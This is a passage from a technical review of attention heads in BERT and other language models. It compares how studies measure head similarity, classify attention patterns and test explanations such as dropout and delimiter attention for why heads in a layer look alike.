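If a map consisted only of columns, every token would have the same weights and receive the same output, so no pair of tokens could stand out. The differences that Halevi and colleagues found must therefore come from attention that departs from the shared columns. These differences are good evidence that similar-looking maps contain relevant differences, but weaker evidence that identical maps lead to different outputs. The researchers also did not change any head to see whether BERT's predictions depended on these differences.

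### Sharing maps and sharing values

A more direct test makes heads share an attention map while each keeps its own value vectors. Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) did this in *CHAI* to make language models more efficient to run. In LLaMA-7B, an older Meta model with 32 heads per layer, they grouped heads that gave similar weights to each token, computed one attention map per group, and used it for every head in the group. In a further experiment, the heads in a group also shared their value vectors.

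| Shared within a group | Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | School science (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8% | 47.5% |
| Attention map | 77.8% | 47.0% |
| Attention map and values | 61.9% | 41.3% |

Sharing maps lowered scores by at most two points. Sharing values as well lowered the PIQA score by about another 16 points, on a test where guessing would score 50%. These heads seem to have needed separate values but only one shared map.

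The experiment probably exaggerates the difference, because value vectors have no fixed coordinate system. Let $R$ be a rotation, and suppose that a second head has the value matrix $W^V R$ and the output matrix $R^\top W^O$. Its combined matrix is

$$W^V R\, R^\top W^O = W^V W^O$$

so with the same map it does exactly the same work as the first head. Its value vectors are rotated, however, and swapping in the first head's values without changing the output matrix would produce the wrong result. Agarwal and colleagues describe no such change, so some of the damage may come from mismatched coordinates.

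*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by learning a linear conversion from one set of heads to another. In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers reconstructed half of the heads' keys or values from those of other heads. Average accuracy on a set of mathematics tasks fell from 36.8% to 34.8% with reconstructed keys and to 32.5% with reconstructed values. Values were again harder to replace, but by a much smaller margin than in *CHAI*. (The models, tasks and selection of heads all differ, so the coordinates may not account for the whole gap.)

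The paper also tracked OLMo-2, an open model with published training checkpoints. During training, the key matrices of heads in the same layer increasingly covered the same directions, while their value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. Keys help decide where a head attends, and values carry what it passes on, so this is what one would expect if the heads attended alike but did different work.

But the heads were far from independent. In Llama-3.1 8B, predictions from five other heads explained about three quarters of the variance in a head's keys, on average ($R^2$ = 0.76). Values were also partly predictable. Heads in these models seem to overlap considerably but not completely.

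### Comparing outputs and weights

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, compared heads by their outputs instead of their attention maps, using the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. The similarity between heads in the same layer varied widely, and in most layers at least one pair had nearly orthogonal outputs. The researchers also translated each head's output into the word it most favoured, and found many different words among the 16 heads of a middle or late layer.

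One orthogonal pair per layer is weak evidence for this view, because 16 heads form 120 pairs and unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. Two random vectors with a thousand entries typically have a cosine similarity about 0.03 from zero. Tan and colleagues also did not compare the attention maps, so the pairs with different outputs may attend to different tokens.

Their causal test is stronger. The model had to retrieve a fact from a long text, and the researchers replaced one head's output with its output for a text containing a different answer. They called a head critical if the replacement removed at least 1% of the model's preference for the right answer. Only 29 heads (6.5%) were critical, and ten layers contained both critical heads and heads with almost no effect. Retrieval collapsed when they disabled the few most important heads, but disabling the same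 number at random did far less damage.

This task therefore depends much more on some heads than on others in the same layer. The other heads may still matter for other tasks. In Tan and colleagues' hybrid model, performance already fell noticeably when only about 10% of heads kept ordinary attention and the rest used a substitute that needs less computation.

Researchers can also compare heads by their weights, which requires no input text. The rotation problem applies here too: *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) points out that two heads can have different query and key matrices and identical attention scores, if one head's matrices are a rotation of the other's. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use a measure that such rotations do not affect. It compares the sets of directions that two matrices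 can read from or write to:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, paired so that each angle is as small as possible. The number of directions per head is $m$. In GPT-2 small, which has the same number and size of heads as BERT-base, the score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. Two random sets would score about $64^2/768 = 5.3$.

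Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the measure on heads whose roles other researchers had identified in a name-completion task, such as heads that attend to the previous token. A pair of heads with the same role outscored a pair without a shared role about 81% of the time, averaged over comparisons of query, key, value and output matrices. But very few pairs shared a role, so most high-scoring pairs did not. Overlap in weights is therefore a clue to a head's function but cannot identify it alone.

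The measure also fails to detect some differences between heads' outputs. Suppose one head passes on the two-entry average $(a, b)$ unchanged, and another turns it into $(-b, a)$. Both read from and write to the whole plane, so their value and output matrices overlap completely, but their outputs are always orthogonal.

### What a test in BERT would need

None of the 2026 studies examined BERT, and their results might not carry over to it. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 differ from BERT in letting a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In Qwen3, groups of heads also share keys and values, while every BERT head has its own.

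The simplest missing measurement is a comparison of attention maps and outputs for the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer. For each pair, researchers would measure the divergence between the maps and the similarity of the outputs after the output matrix, using the same text. They should report separately the tokens for which both heads attend mainly to delimiters. They should also report the lengths of the output vectors, because the direction of a nearly zero vector means little. If pairs with almost identical maps had outputs no more alike than those of other pairs, map similarity would be a poor guide to function. The projection kernel, which anyone can calculate from the published model, would add a check on the weights.

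Two heads' outputs could be similar overall but differ in the part that affects BERT's predictions, so a causal test is also necessary. Researchers could give the first head the second head's attention map, keep the first head's values unchanged, and measure the change in BERT's loss on masked words. They could then replace the first head's whole output with the best linear prediction from the second head's output and measure the loss again. If replacing the map raised the loss only a little but replacing the output raised it a lot, the two heads would attend alike and do different work. If neither change raised the loss much, the second head could probably replace the first, at least for predicting masked words.

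## How many distinct patterns there are

Published lists for BERT contain four, five or six patterns, mainly because researchers count differently. They differ on whether to label a head or a single attention map, and on whether a head can have more than one label. The amount of attention required for a label also varies greatly. These differences affect all three explanations of BERT's repeated patterns, because each relies on claims about how many heads are of one kind.

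### Lists made by eye

Vig (2019), in *Deconstructing BERT*, listed six patterns in BERT-base, according to where a token's attention mostly goes:

1. the next word
2. the previous word
3. identical or related words, including the word itself
4. identical or related words in the other sentence
5. other words that help to predict the word
6. delimiter tokens

Vig tried various inputs and illustrated each pattern with one head on the same two sentences, *I went to the store* and *At the store, I bought fresh strawberries*. The patterns overlap even in these examples. In the map for the third pattern, the first *store* attends mostly to itself and to the second *store* in the other sentence, so the map would also fit the fourth pattern. In the map for the fifth, the two pieces of *strawberries* attend to each other, but much of the attention goes to [CLS], as in the sixth. Vig compared such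 visualisations to Rorschach tests and called some of the patterns "somewhat subjective". His list has no category for broad attention.

Other researchers classify the same behaviour differently. Rogers and colleagues describe a 2018 scheme by Raganato and Tiedemann that covers attention to the token itself, to its neighbours and to the end of the sentence. Clark and colleagues separate attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, which Vig groups into one pattern, and add broad attention. Kovaleva and colleagues merge attention to the previous and next word into one diagonal type, and most of what Vig splits into patterns 3 to 5 would fall into their heterogeneous type. Much of the difference between five and six patterns therefore comes from which distinctions researchers chose to name.

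### Letting an algorithm form the groups

Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, tried to take human judgement out of the labelling. They studied the 384 heads of a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and ran it on 1,000 SQuAD examples. They then described each head by 21 numbers, averaged over all tokens and examples. Four of these are the shares of attention that go to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops. One is the share that tokens give themselves, and the other sixteen are the shares that go to ordinary tokens at increasing distances:

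$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L} \; \sum_{t = iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} \alpha_{s,\, s \pm t}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the input, $s$ is the attending token and $t$ is the distance to the token it attends to. The windows scale with the input's length, so each covers ten distances in a 160-token example. The 21 shares add up to 1.

The researchers grouped the heads with k-means. This algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres, assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It looks for the grouping that minimises

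$$\sum_{h=1}^{384} \lVert z_h - \mu_{c(h)} \rVert^2$$

where $z_h$ is the list of 21 numbers for head $h$ and $\mu_{c(h)}$ is the centre of its group. The user chooses $k$, and the algorithm returns that many groups whether or not the data contain any. Guan and colleagues chose four because four groups were visible when they plotted the heads with t-SNE. A second clustering method, a Gaussian mixture model, gave similar results.

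| Type | Where the attention goes | Share of heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant tokens, with little to delimiters | 26.04% | Mainly the first |
| Diagonal | Nearby tokens, with some to delimiters | 25.56% | Almost all |
| Dense and vertical | Distant tokens and delimiters | 34.11% | Mainly the middle |
| Vertical | Mostly delimiters | 13.28% | Mainly the higher |

The printed shares add up to only 98.99%, probably because the diagonal share, 25.56%, is a misprint for 26.56%. The other three shares correspond to whole numbers of heads (100, 131 and 51), but 25.56% of the 384 heads is 98.15. A share of 26.56% would correspond to 102 heads, and the four groups would then add up to 384.

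Guan and colleagues tested whether the groups were stable by refitting the clustering ten times on random halves of the data. About 96% of heads stayed in the same group every time in the pre-trained model and the models fine-tuned on SQuAD and MRPC, compared with 94% in the model fine-tuned on MNLI. Between 14 and 22 of the 384 heads moved, depending on the model. The mix of types was similar in all four models, although fine-tuning changed the type of some heads in the highest layers.

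However, stability is weak evidence that there are four patterns. Guan and colleagues also got stable results with three and five clusters, but rejected those because people could not tell the resulting patterns apart, so human judgement settled the count. Stability also does not show that there are gaps between the groups. If heads were spread evenly along a line, k-means with $k = 4$ would cut the line into quarters. Refitting on similar data would put the cuts in nearly the same places, and only the heads close to a cut would change clusters.

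The choice of features also determines which types can appear. The distance windows combine both directions, so a previous-word head and a next-word head get almost the same 21 numbers and fall into the same group, although the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is close to the maximum. No feature records which sentence a token belongs to, so Kovaleva and colleagues' block type could not have formed its own group.

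Averaging also hides whether a head switches between [SEP] and distant words from token to token or always divides its attention between them. Both kinds of head can have the same 21 numbers, and both would probably count as dense and vertical. If attention to [SEP] is a no-op, we would expect switching. Some heads in the largest group may therefore switch between two clear patterns rather than have a single blurred one.

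### A separate test for each role

K-means gives each head exactly one label. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested each role independently to see whether a head can have several. They also objected that earlier studies used a different score for each role and relied on averages without checking their statistical significance.

They pre-trained their own BERT-base on Wikipedia and a collection of books, fine-tuned a copy on each of four GLUE tasks (QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2), and ran each copy on 1,000 test inputs. For every token and role, they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens to which a head with that role should attend:

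- For the local role, it contains the token itself and its neighbours up to two places away, five tokens in all.
- For the delimiter role, it contains [CLS] and [SEP], but no punctuation.
- For the block role, it contains the tokens of the same sentence.
- For the syntactic role, it contains tokens that have a grammatical relation to the current one, which the researchers identified with automatic parsing software.

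The sieve bias score compares the average weight inside the sieve with the average weight over the whole input. For token $i$, a sieve $S$ and an input of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{n}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The second form follows because the weights from one token sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens scores 1 for every role. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the five local tokens of a 50-token input scores 0.3 × 50/5 = 3 for the local role.

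Pande and colleagues gave a head a role if its mean score over inputs was significantly above 3. They chose this threshold because it was the first whole number above the average of all scores, about 2.8. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is 3 or less, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar{\beta} - 3}{s / \sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar{\beta}$ is the mean score over $N$ = 1,000 inputs and $s$ is the standard deviation. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if $z$ is above 1.645. If the scores have a standard deviation of 4, for example, a mean of 3.21 is enough.

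With samples this large, the test changes few labels, and the choice of threshold matters far more. A head that fails the test despite an observed mean above 3 has a p-value between 0.05 and 0.5. Only 1.8% of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95, so checking only whether the mean exceeded 3 would have changed at most 1.8% of the decisions.

The test can also pass heads whose high averages come from a few unusual inputs, although it was introduced partly to exclude them. For example, a head that scores 1 on nine inputs out of ten and 30 on the tenth has a mean of 3.9, a standard deviation of 8.7 and a $z$ of about 3.3. It passes easily because the test checks only whether the mean is above 3, even though the head shows no preference on 90% of inputs.

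Averaged over the four tasks, 73.43% of heads (about 106 of 144) were delimiter heads, and 9.37% had no role. Many heads had more than one role. When the researchers split the four roles into nine narrower ones, such as attending only to [SEP] or attending from a verb's object to the verb, one head in the QNLI model qualified for eight of them. Heads with many roles were most common in the middle layers for three of the tasks and in the earlier layers for QQP.

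### What the threshold requires

A score of 3 can correspond to very different amounts of attention. Rearranging the formula, the share of attention that a head must give to the sieve is $3|S|/n$, which shrinks as the input gets longer:

| Role | Tokens in the sieve | 30-token input | 60-token input | 128-token input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic, one related word | 1 | 10% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Delimiter, two sentences | 3 | 30% | 15% | 7.0% |
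| Local | 5 | 50% | 25% | 11.7% |

In a 128-token input, a head thus counts as a delimiter head if at least about 7% of its attention goes to [CLS] and the two [SEP] tokens. A head that gives them 8% and spreads the other 92% evenly over the remaining 125 tokens scores 3.4 and qualifies, yet its entropy is 4.81 nats, out of a maximum of 4.85. It would be extremely broad by Clark and colleagues' measurements, and Guan and colleagues' clustering would almost certainly classify it as dense. Requiring half of the attention, the level Clark and colleagues often used to describe strong patterns, would raise the threshold to about 21 at this length.

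This helps to explain why the delimiter counts differ so much. Guan and colleagues count commas and full stops as delimiters, yet their vertical type and their dense and vertical type together make up 47% of heads. Pande and colleagues leave out punctuation and still get 73%. The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because the models, sizes and tasks also differ, and many GLUE inputs are much shorter than 128 tokens, which raises the threshold. Guan and colleagues' diagonal heads also give some attention to delimiters and would often pass Pande and colleagues' test. But the 73% figure should not be read as the share of heads that attend mainly to delimiters.

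The share of heads counted as positional varies similarly. Clark and colleagues, using a 50% cut-off, count 6% of heads in BERT-base. The diagonal type includes about 27% of heads in BERT-large, because its definition allows a wider neighbourhood and a good deal of attention elsewhere.

The block role has a different problem. Suppose that an input consists of two sentences with $a$ and $b$ tokens, and leave aside the delimiters, so that $n = a + b$. A perfect block head scores $n/a$ for each token of the first sentence and $n/b$ for each token of the second. Its average over all tokens is

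$$\frac{a \cdot (n/a) + b \cdot (n/b)}{n} = 2$$

however long the two sentences are. Counting the delimiters raises this only slightly at ordinary lengths, so a plain average over tokens could hardly ever reach 3. Pande and colleagues nevertheless report many block heads, especially in the first layer. Their calculation must differ from a plain average in some way that the paper does not explain. If $n$ included the padding that brings short inputs up to a fixed length, for instance, block scores could exceed 3, but the bar for delimiters would also be lower than it appears.

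### Grammar and position in the same head

On average, 70.9% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, ranging from 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.73 to 0.85. Pande and colleagues attribute this overlap to grammatically related words being close together. Heads that link subjects to verbs often favoured the following tokens, and heads that link objects to verbs often favoured the preceding ones, which matches English word order.

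The scoring makes this overlap hard to avoid. For example, a head might give half of its attention evenly to the five local tokens in a 40-token input and spread the rest over the other 35. Each local token gets 10% of the attention, so the head's local score is 4, and a syntactically related word within two places also has a score of 4. Even if a fifth of related words are further away, the average syntactic score is 3.3, so the head gets both the local and syntactic labels without using any grammar.

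Clark and colleagues compare heads with a fixed-offset baseline, which guards against mistaking positional attention for grammatical knowledge. Pande and colleagues compare each head only with even attention, so their syntactic label is weaker evidence of that knowledge. A high overlap between the syntactic and local roles may mean that many heads do both jobs, or that the two labels describe the same behavior.

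Researchers also disagree about which patterns fine-tuning strengthens. Pande and colleagues found that delimiter scores fell in the last four layers, mainly because attention to [SEP] fell, while block scores rose. Kovaleva and colleagues had concluded that fine-tuning made BERT rely more on vertical patterns, and their seven tasks included all four that Pande and colleagues used. The two groups started from different pre-trained models and measured the patterns differently, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

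In the summary of *The Heads Hypothesis*, Pande (2021) takes the fall in attention to [SEP] as support for the view that [SEP] serves as a no-op, since fine-tuning would give the final layers something to do. But attention to [SEP] would also fall if [SEP] held information from pre-training that the new task did not need.

### Newer classifications

Recent studies agree most on broad trends across layers. In Pande's summary, heads that attend to [CLS] appear in the early layers and heads that attend to [SEP] in the later ones. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports the same order in BERT-base and in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder, with complete specialisation on the opening token in early layers and on the closing token in middle and late layers. This classification covers only which token acts as the attention sink, not how a head distributes the rest of its attention.

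A study of image models offers a numerical check that the BERT clusterings lack. Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, clustered the heads of two versions of DINOv2, an encoder that processes patches of an image in place of words. The larger version has 144 heads, like BERT-base. For each number of clusters from 2 to 10, they calculated the silhouette score, which for a single head is

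$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is the head's average distance from the other heads in its own cluster, and $b$ is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the head lies about midway between two of them.

The average scores were between 0.07 and 0.14. At a score of 0.1, a head is only 10% closer to its own cluster than to the next. The best number of clusters also varied with the model and the set of images. For the larger model, it was two on one set and nine on the other. Książek and colleagues therefore treat their clusters as tendencies rather than sharp groups. They compared heads using only the peak attention from the [CLS] token on each image, so the heads might separate better if compared on their full attention maps.

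Two other 2026 studies examined models in which tokens attend only to earlier text, and both found mixed behaviour within heads. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. He set aside attention to sinks and divided the rest among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 places back, or to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Only one head was nearly pure, meaning that one operation accounted for nearly all of its remaining attention, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for 23% of the remaining attention.

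Those numbers depend heavily on the categories. When Oskin counted attention to distant function words as another operation, the number of mixed heads rose from 18 to 91. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads were reclassified as nearly pure local heads. Oskin suggests that the clear types in earlier studies of head roles also appear only when researchers merge local operations into larger categories.

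Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, looked for patterns without naming any in advance. They trained an image model to fill in missing parts of attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of code models. They then clustered the image model's internal representations of about 110,000 maps for each head separately, using a method that does not need a preset number of clusters. Some heads produced only a few kinds of map and others a wide variety, particularly in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 model. A single label for a head with such varied maps would depend on which inputs the researchers used.

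The automatic method is also biased because it represents each map as a whole. It put maps with similar square structures at different scales into different clusters, though a person might have counted them as one pattern.

A head's single label can also come from a vote. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) sorts heads of LLaMA-2-7B and other models into Retriever, Mixer and Reset types. It finds each head's most common label across the positions in each text, then takes the most common of those labels across texts. If a head behaves like a Mixer at 40% of positions, a Retriever at 35% and a Reset head at 25%, it counts as a Mixer, although it behaves differently at most positions.

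### Separate types or a continuum

For most of BERT's heads, the types look more like regions of a continuum than separate categories. Guan and colleagues' largest group is a mixture of two others, their diagonal heads also have vertical stripes, and Kovaleva and colleagues needed a combined vertical and diagonal type. Two quantities would describe most of these groups: how much attention goes to delimiters, and how far away the rest goes. Vertical heads give delimiters a lot of attention, diagonal heads give the rest of theirs to nearby tokens, and the other two groups differ mainly in how much attention delimiters receive.

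Some heads, such as the most consistent next-word heads, are at the extremes of this range and are easy to recognise. The evidence for separate types is these heads and the groups visible in Guan and colleagues' t-SNE plot and Clark and colleagues' map of BERT-base. Neither study reports how large the gaps between groups are. Guan and colleagues also found that removing different types of head had very different effects on accuracy, but removing heads from distant regions of a continuum would also have very different effects.

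Researchers could settle whether BERT's heads form separate types or a continuum by calculating silhouette scores from the 21 features, or by projecting the heads of two neighbouring groups onto the line between their centres. If the types are separate, there would be a gap in the middle of the line. Researchers would also need to examine the rows of individual attention maps, because averaging would place a head that switches between two sharp patterns in that gap.

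Until then, counts of heads by type are meaningful only when reported with the rule used to classify the heads. Two heads with the same label may differ more than two heads with different labels that fall near the boundary between types, which is another reason not to treat a shared label as evidence that one head is redundant.

| Scheme | Model | Unit labelled | Method | Categories | Exclusive or overlapping |
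|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig | BERT-base | Example heads | By eye | 6 | Overlapping |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Head, averaged over inputs | Average attention and entropy | Previous, next, [CLS], [SEP], punctuation, broad | Not every head assigned |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base, mostly fine-tuned | Single map | Hand labels and an image classifier | 5 | Exclusive |
| Guan and colleagues | BERT-large | Head, averaged over inputs | K-means on 21 features | 4 | Exclusive |
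| Pande and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Head, tested over inputs | Threshold and significance test | 4, or 9 when subdivided | Overlapping |
| Książek and colleagues | DINOv2 (images) | Head | Spectral clustering | 2 to 10 tried | Exclusive, weakly separated |
| Oskin | Mistral-7B | Shares of each head's attention | Fixed rules | 12, or 4 families | Overlapping |
| Katzy and colleagues | StarCoder2 (code) | Single map | Learned features and clustering | Varies by head | Several per head |
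| *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* | LLaMA-2-7B and others | Head | Vote over positions and texts | 3 | Exclusive |

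## Why heads in the same layer look alike

Researchers can also compare BERT's heads directly, without sorting them into types. On Clark and colleagues' map, heads in the same layer tend to be close together, but a flat map distorts distances, and their explanation was a guess. In *On Attention Redundancy* (2021), Bian, Huang and colleagues examined the actual distances between heads and tested the guess by retraining BERT. They confirmed that heads in the same layer resemble each other, but the reason is still unclear. Much of the resemblance may come from shared attention to [SEP].

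### Distances between all 144 heads

Bian and colleagues ran BERT-base on up to 1,000 examples from each of eight GLUE tasks and recorded the distance between every pair of heads in a 144-by-144 table. To keep the result from depending on one measure, they did this with seven distance functions, all scaled from 0 to 1.

Four of the functions are token-based, meaning they compare two heads' attention weights one token at a time and average the results. They use the Jensen-Shannon distance, cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. The other three are sentence-based and compare two whole attention maps at once, using distance correlation, the Procrustes coefficient and canonical correlation.

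Under both kinds of measure, heads in the same layer or in neighbouring layers were more similar than heads in layers far apart. Token-based measures grouped the layers into three clusters (1 to 4, 5 to 10 and 11 to 12), and the last two also formed a larger cluster. Sentence-based measures gave less distinct clusters. The ten middle layers formed one loose group, and heads in the same layer were similar mainly in the first and last layers. Bian and colleagues present these results as heat maps, without separate averages for same-layer and different-layer pairs.

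The two kinds of measure can give opposite results for the same pair of heads. Distance correlation compares the distances between tokens' rows of weights in one map with the corresponding distances in the other. In an ideal previous-token or next-token head, every row puts all its weight on a different token, so any two rows are equally far apart (√2). Apart from the ends of the text, the two heads are therefore identical by distance correlation, but their Jensen-Shannon distance is 1, the maximum.

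Attention to [SEP] has the opposite effect. If every token gives [SEP] the same share of its attention, that share cancels when one row is subtracted from another, so it does not affect distance correlation, but token-based measures count it in full.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the distances between heads. On CoLA, the distance tables for the pre-trained and fine-tuned models differed by 0.035 on average, and the pre-trained and fine-tuned tables were highly correlated for every task and measure. The tables for different tasks also resembled each other. The resemblance between heads therefore comes from pre-training and depends little on the choice of text.

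Bian and colleagues then gave the pre-trained model 1,000 random sequences of tokens. The distances still correlated strongly with those for real sentences, even though random sequences contain no grammar or meaning.

### Resemblance between neighbouring layers

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, looked for similar heads in different layers. They measured similarity by

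$$S(A, A') = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left| \alpha_{ij} - \alpha'_{ij} \right|$$

where $A$ and $A'$ are two heads' attention maps for a text of $n$ tokens. The score is the share of attention that both heads place on the same tokens. A score of 0.8 means that they agree on 80% of their weight.

Each head in a 24-layer BERT with 16 heads per layer was matched with the most similar head in the layer below, using 10,000 Wikipedia examples. The best-matched head in a layer typically had a similarity score of about 0.8. The head ranked fifth from the bottom scored about 0.6, and the worst-matched head scored below 0.5.

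These scores are higher than the similarity of a typical pair because each is the best of 16 possible matches. Attention to delimiters could also account for much of each score. Two heads that each put 60% of their attention on the final [SEP] score at least 0.6, even if the rest of their attention doesn't overlap. Still, the result means that an explanation should cover similarity between heads in neighbouring layers as well as in the same layer.

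One simple explanation is that similar heads have similar inputs. All heads in a layer receive the same token vectors, and the next layer receives those vectors with modest changes. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neighbouring layers also have similar attention in newer models such as LLaMA3-8B, and attributes this to the layers' similar representations. In these models, as in BERT, the same layers resemble each other almost regardless of the input text.

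Shared inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because each head has its own query and key matrices. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that if two heads have independent random matrices with mean zero, their scores before the softmax, $s_{ij}$ and $s'_{ij}$, satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s_{ij} - s'_{ij})^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_{ij}^2\big]$$

This is the expected squared difference between unrelated numbers, even though both heads receive the same vectors. However, the proof does not cover the softmax. If all the scores are close to zero, both heads spread their attention almost evenly, so their maps are nearly identical even though their scores are unrelated.

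Bhojanapalli and colleagues also trained one six-layer BERT on Wikipedia and another on random data. The Wikipedia model had more similar heads across layers, whether they tested the two models on Wikipedia or on random data. Similarity depended more on the training data than on the test data, which agrees with Bian and colleagues' result for random sequences. If both models used the same dropout rate, as they presumably did, dropout alone can't explain why the Wikipedia model's heads were more alike.

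### Attention dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in a network to zero at each training step so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Clark and colleagues suggested it as a possible cause of the resemblance, because attention dropout zeroes some attention weights.

They did not describe a mechanism, but duplicate heads could act as a backup. At BERT's dropout rate of 0.1, a head loses its connection to a particular word in one training step out of ten. If two heads attend to that word, both lose it in only one step out of a hundred. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, propose something similar for factual knowledge. They suspect that dropout makes BERT store several independent copies of a fact, which would explain why one editing method changed facts more successfully in models trained without dropout.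 (Another editing method worked equally well with and without it.)

To test the effect on heads, Bian and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on the masked-word task at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They varied two rates, separately and together:

- attention dropout, within the heads
- hidden dropout, in the linear step that combines the heads' outputs

They define attention dropout differently from Clark and colleagues, writing that it deactivates some of the trained parameters in a head's query, key and value matrices. This would disturb a head's scores for many tokens at once, whereas zeroing an attention weight, as in Clark and colleagues' definition, cuts the connection between two tokens. The description may be loose, since standard BERT software applies attention dropout to the weights after the softmax. But if it is literally correct, the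 experiment tested a different kind of dropout from the one Clark and colleagues had suggested.

As the dropout rate increased, the average Jensen-Shannon distance between heads fell until the rate reached 0.2, rose until about 0.7, and then fell sharply. By contrast, heads became steadily more alike when measured by distance correlation. Hidden dropout had a larger effect than attention dropout on both measures.

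Between dropout rates of 0 and 0.2, a range that includes BERT's own rate, both measures changed in a direction consistent with Clark and colleagues' suggestion. But the average Jensen-Shannon distance varied only between about 0.56 and 0.61 across all rates, so heads were almost as alike without dropout as with it.

The two measures could disagree at middle dropout rates because more dropout leads heads to attend to different fixed offsets. This would increase the Jensen-Shannon distance between the heads, while distance correlation would treat them as more alike, as it does with previous-token and next-token heads. Bian and colleagues did not check whether this happened. A model that loses most of its signals may learn very little, and heads that have learned little all attend broadly, so the sharp fall at the highest rates may have little to do with backup copies.

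The experiment also provides little evidence about heads in the same layer. Bian and colleagues averaged the distance over all pairs of heads in the table, and less than 8% of those pairs come from the same layer. If dropout lowered the distance between heads in the same layer by 0.1 and left all other pairs unchanged, the overall average would fall by only 0.008.

Later models give another reason to doubt that dropout is necessary for heads to look alike. Agarwal and colleagues found that many heads within a layer of LLaMA-7B attend to the same tokens, especially in the later layers. According to Liu and colleagues, LLaMA's developers do not report using dropout. However, LLaMA is a different kind of model from BERT, and its heads could be similar for a different reason.

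Liu and colleagues trained and published BERT-base models on 10 billion tokens of web text, with and without dropout. The models without dropout predicted masked words better and scored higher on question answering. Liu and colleagues did not compare the attention heads, but anyone could now calculate the distances between heads in the same layer for both versions, which would be a cleaner test of whether dropout makes heads alike.

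### The format of BERT's inputs

Bian and colleagues suggest that the stable pattern of distances comes from the format of BERT's inputs. Heads that attend mostly to [CLS] and [SEP] would look alike on any text, which could explain why the distances barely change between tasks.

The token-based clusters fit this suggestion. They roughly match the layers in which Clark and colleagues found attention to [CLS] (early), [SEP] (middle) and punctuation (late). Bian and colleagues instead interpret the clusters as a sign that heads in nearby layers extract similar features.

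Differences between tasks give weaker support. The distances for CoLA and SST-2, whose inputs are single sentences with only one [SEP], were more similar to each other than to those for other tasks. But the paraphrase tasks also formed a group apart from the inference tasks, and format can't explain that difference because inputs for both contain two sentences and two [SEP] tokens.

The result for random sequences would be the best evidence, but Bian and colleagues do not say whether those sequences contained [CLS] and [SEP]. Attention to these tokens, if they were present, could have preserved the pattern. If heads in the same layer resemble each other even without delimiters, the explanation from input format becomes doubtful. Positional heads could produce part of the pattern either way, since they attend to the same offsets in random text as in real sentences. Researchers could settle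 the question by running the same random sequences with and without the special tokens.

Format also can't easily explain why heads were more alike in the model trained on Wikipedia than in the one trained on random data. If the random data contained the usual special tokens, both models had the same input format. But if heads use attention to delimiters as a no-op, a model may need natural text to develop strong attention to them, because random data gives heads few functions to learn and so little need for a no-op.

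### Removing [SEP] from the comparison

Shared attention to [SEP] can make unrelated heads look alike. Suppose that for the token *bark*, one head gives 0.9 of its weight to [SEP] and 0.1 to *dogs*, while another gives 0.9 to [SEP] and 0.1 to *loudly*. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.1 bits, so they look very similar. If we remove [SEP] and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, the first head gives all its weight to *dogs* and the second gives all its weight to *loudly*, which raises the divergence to 1 bit, the maximum.

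In general, if two heads both give a share $s$ of their attention to [SEP], then

$$\mathrm{JS} = (1 - s)\,\widetilde{\mathrm{JS}}$$

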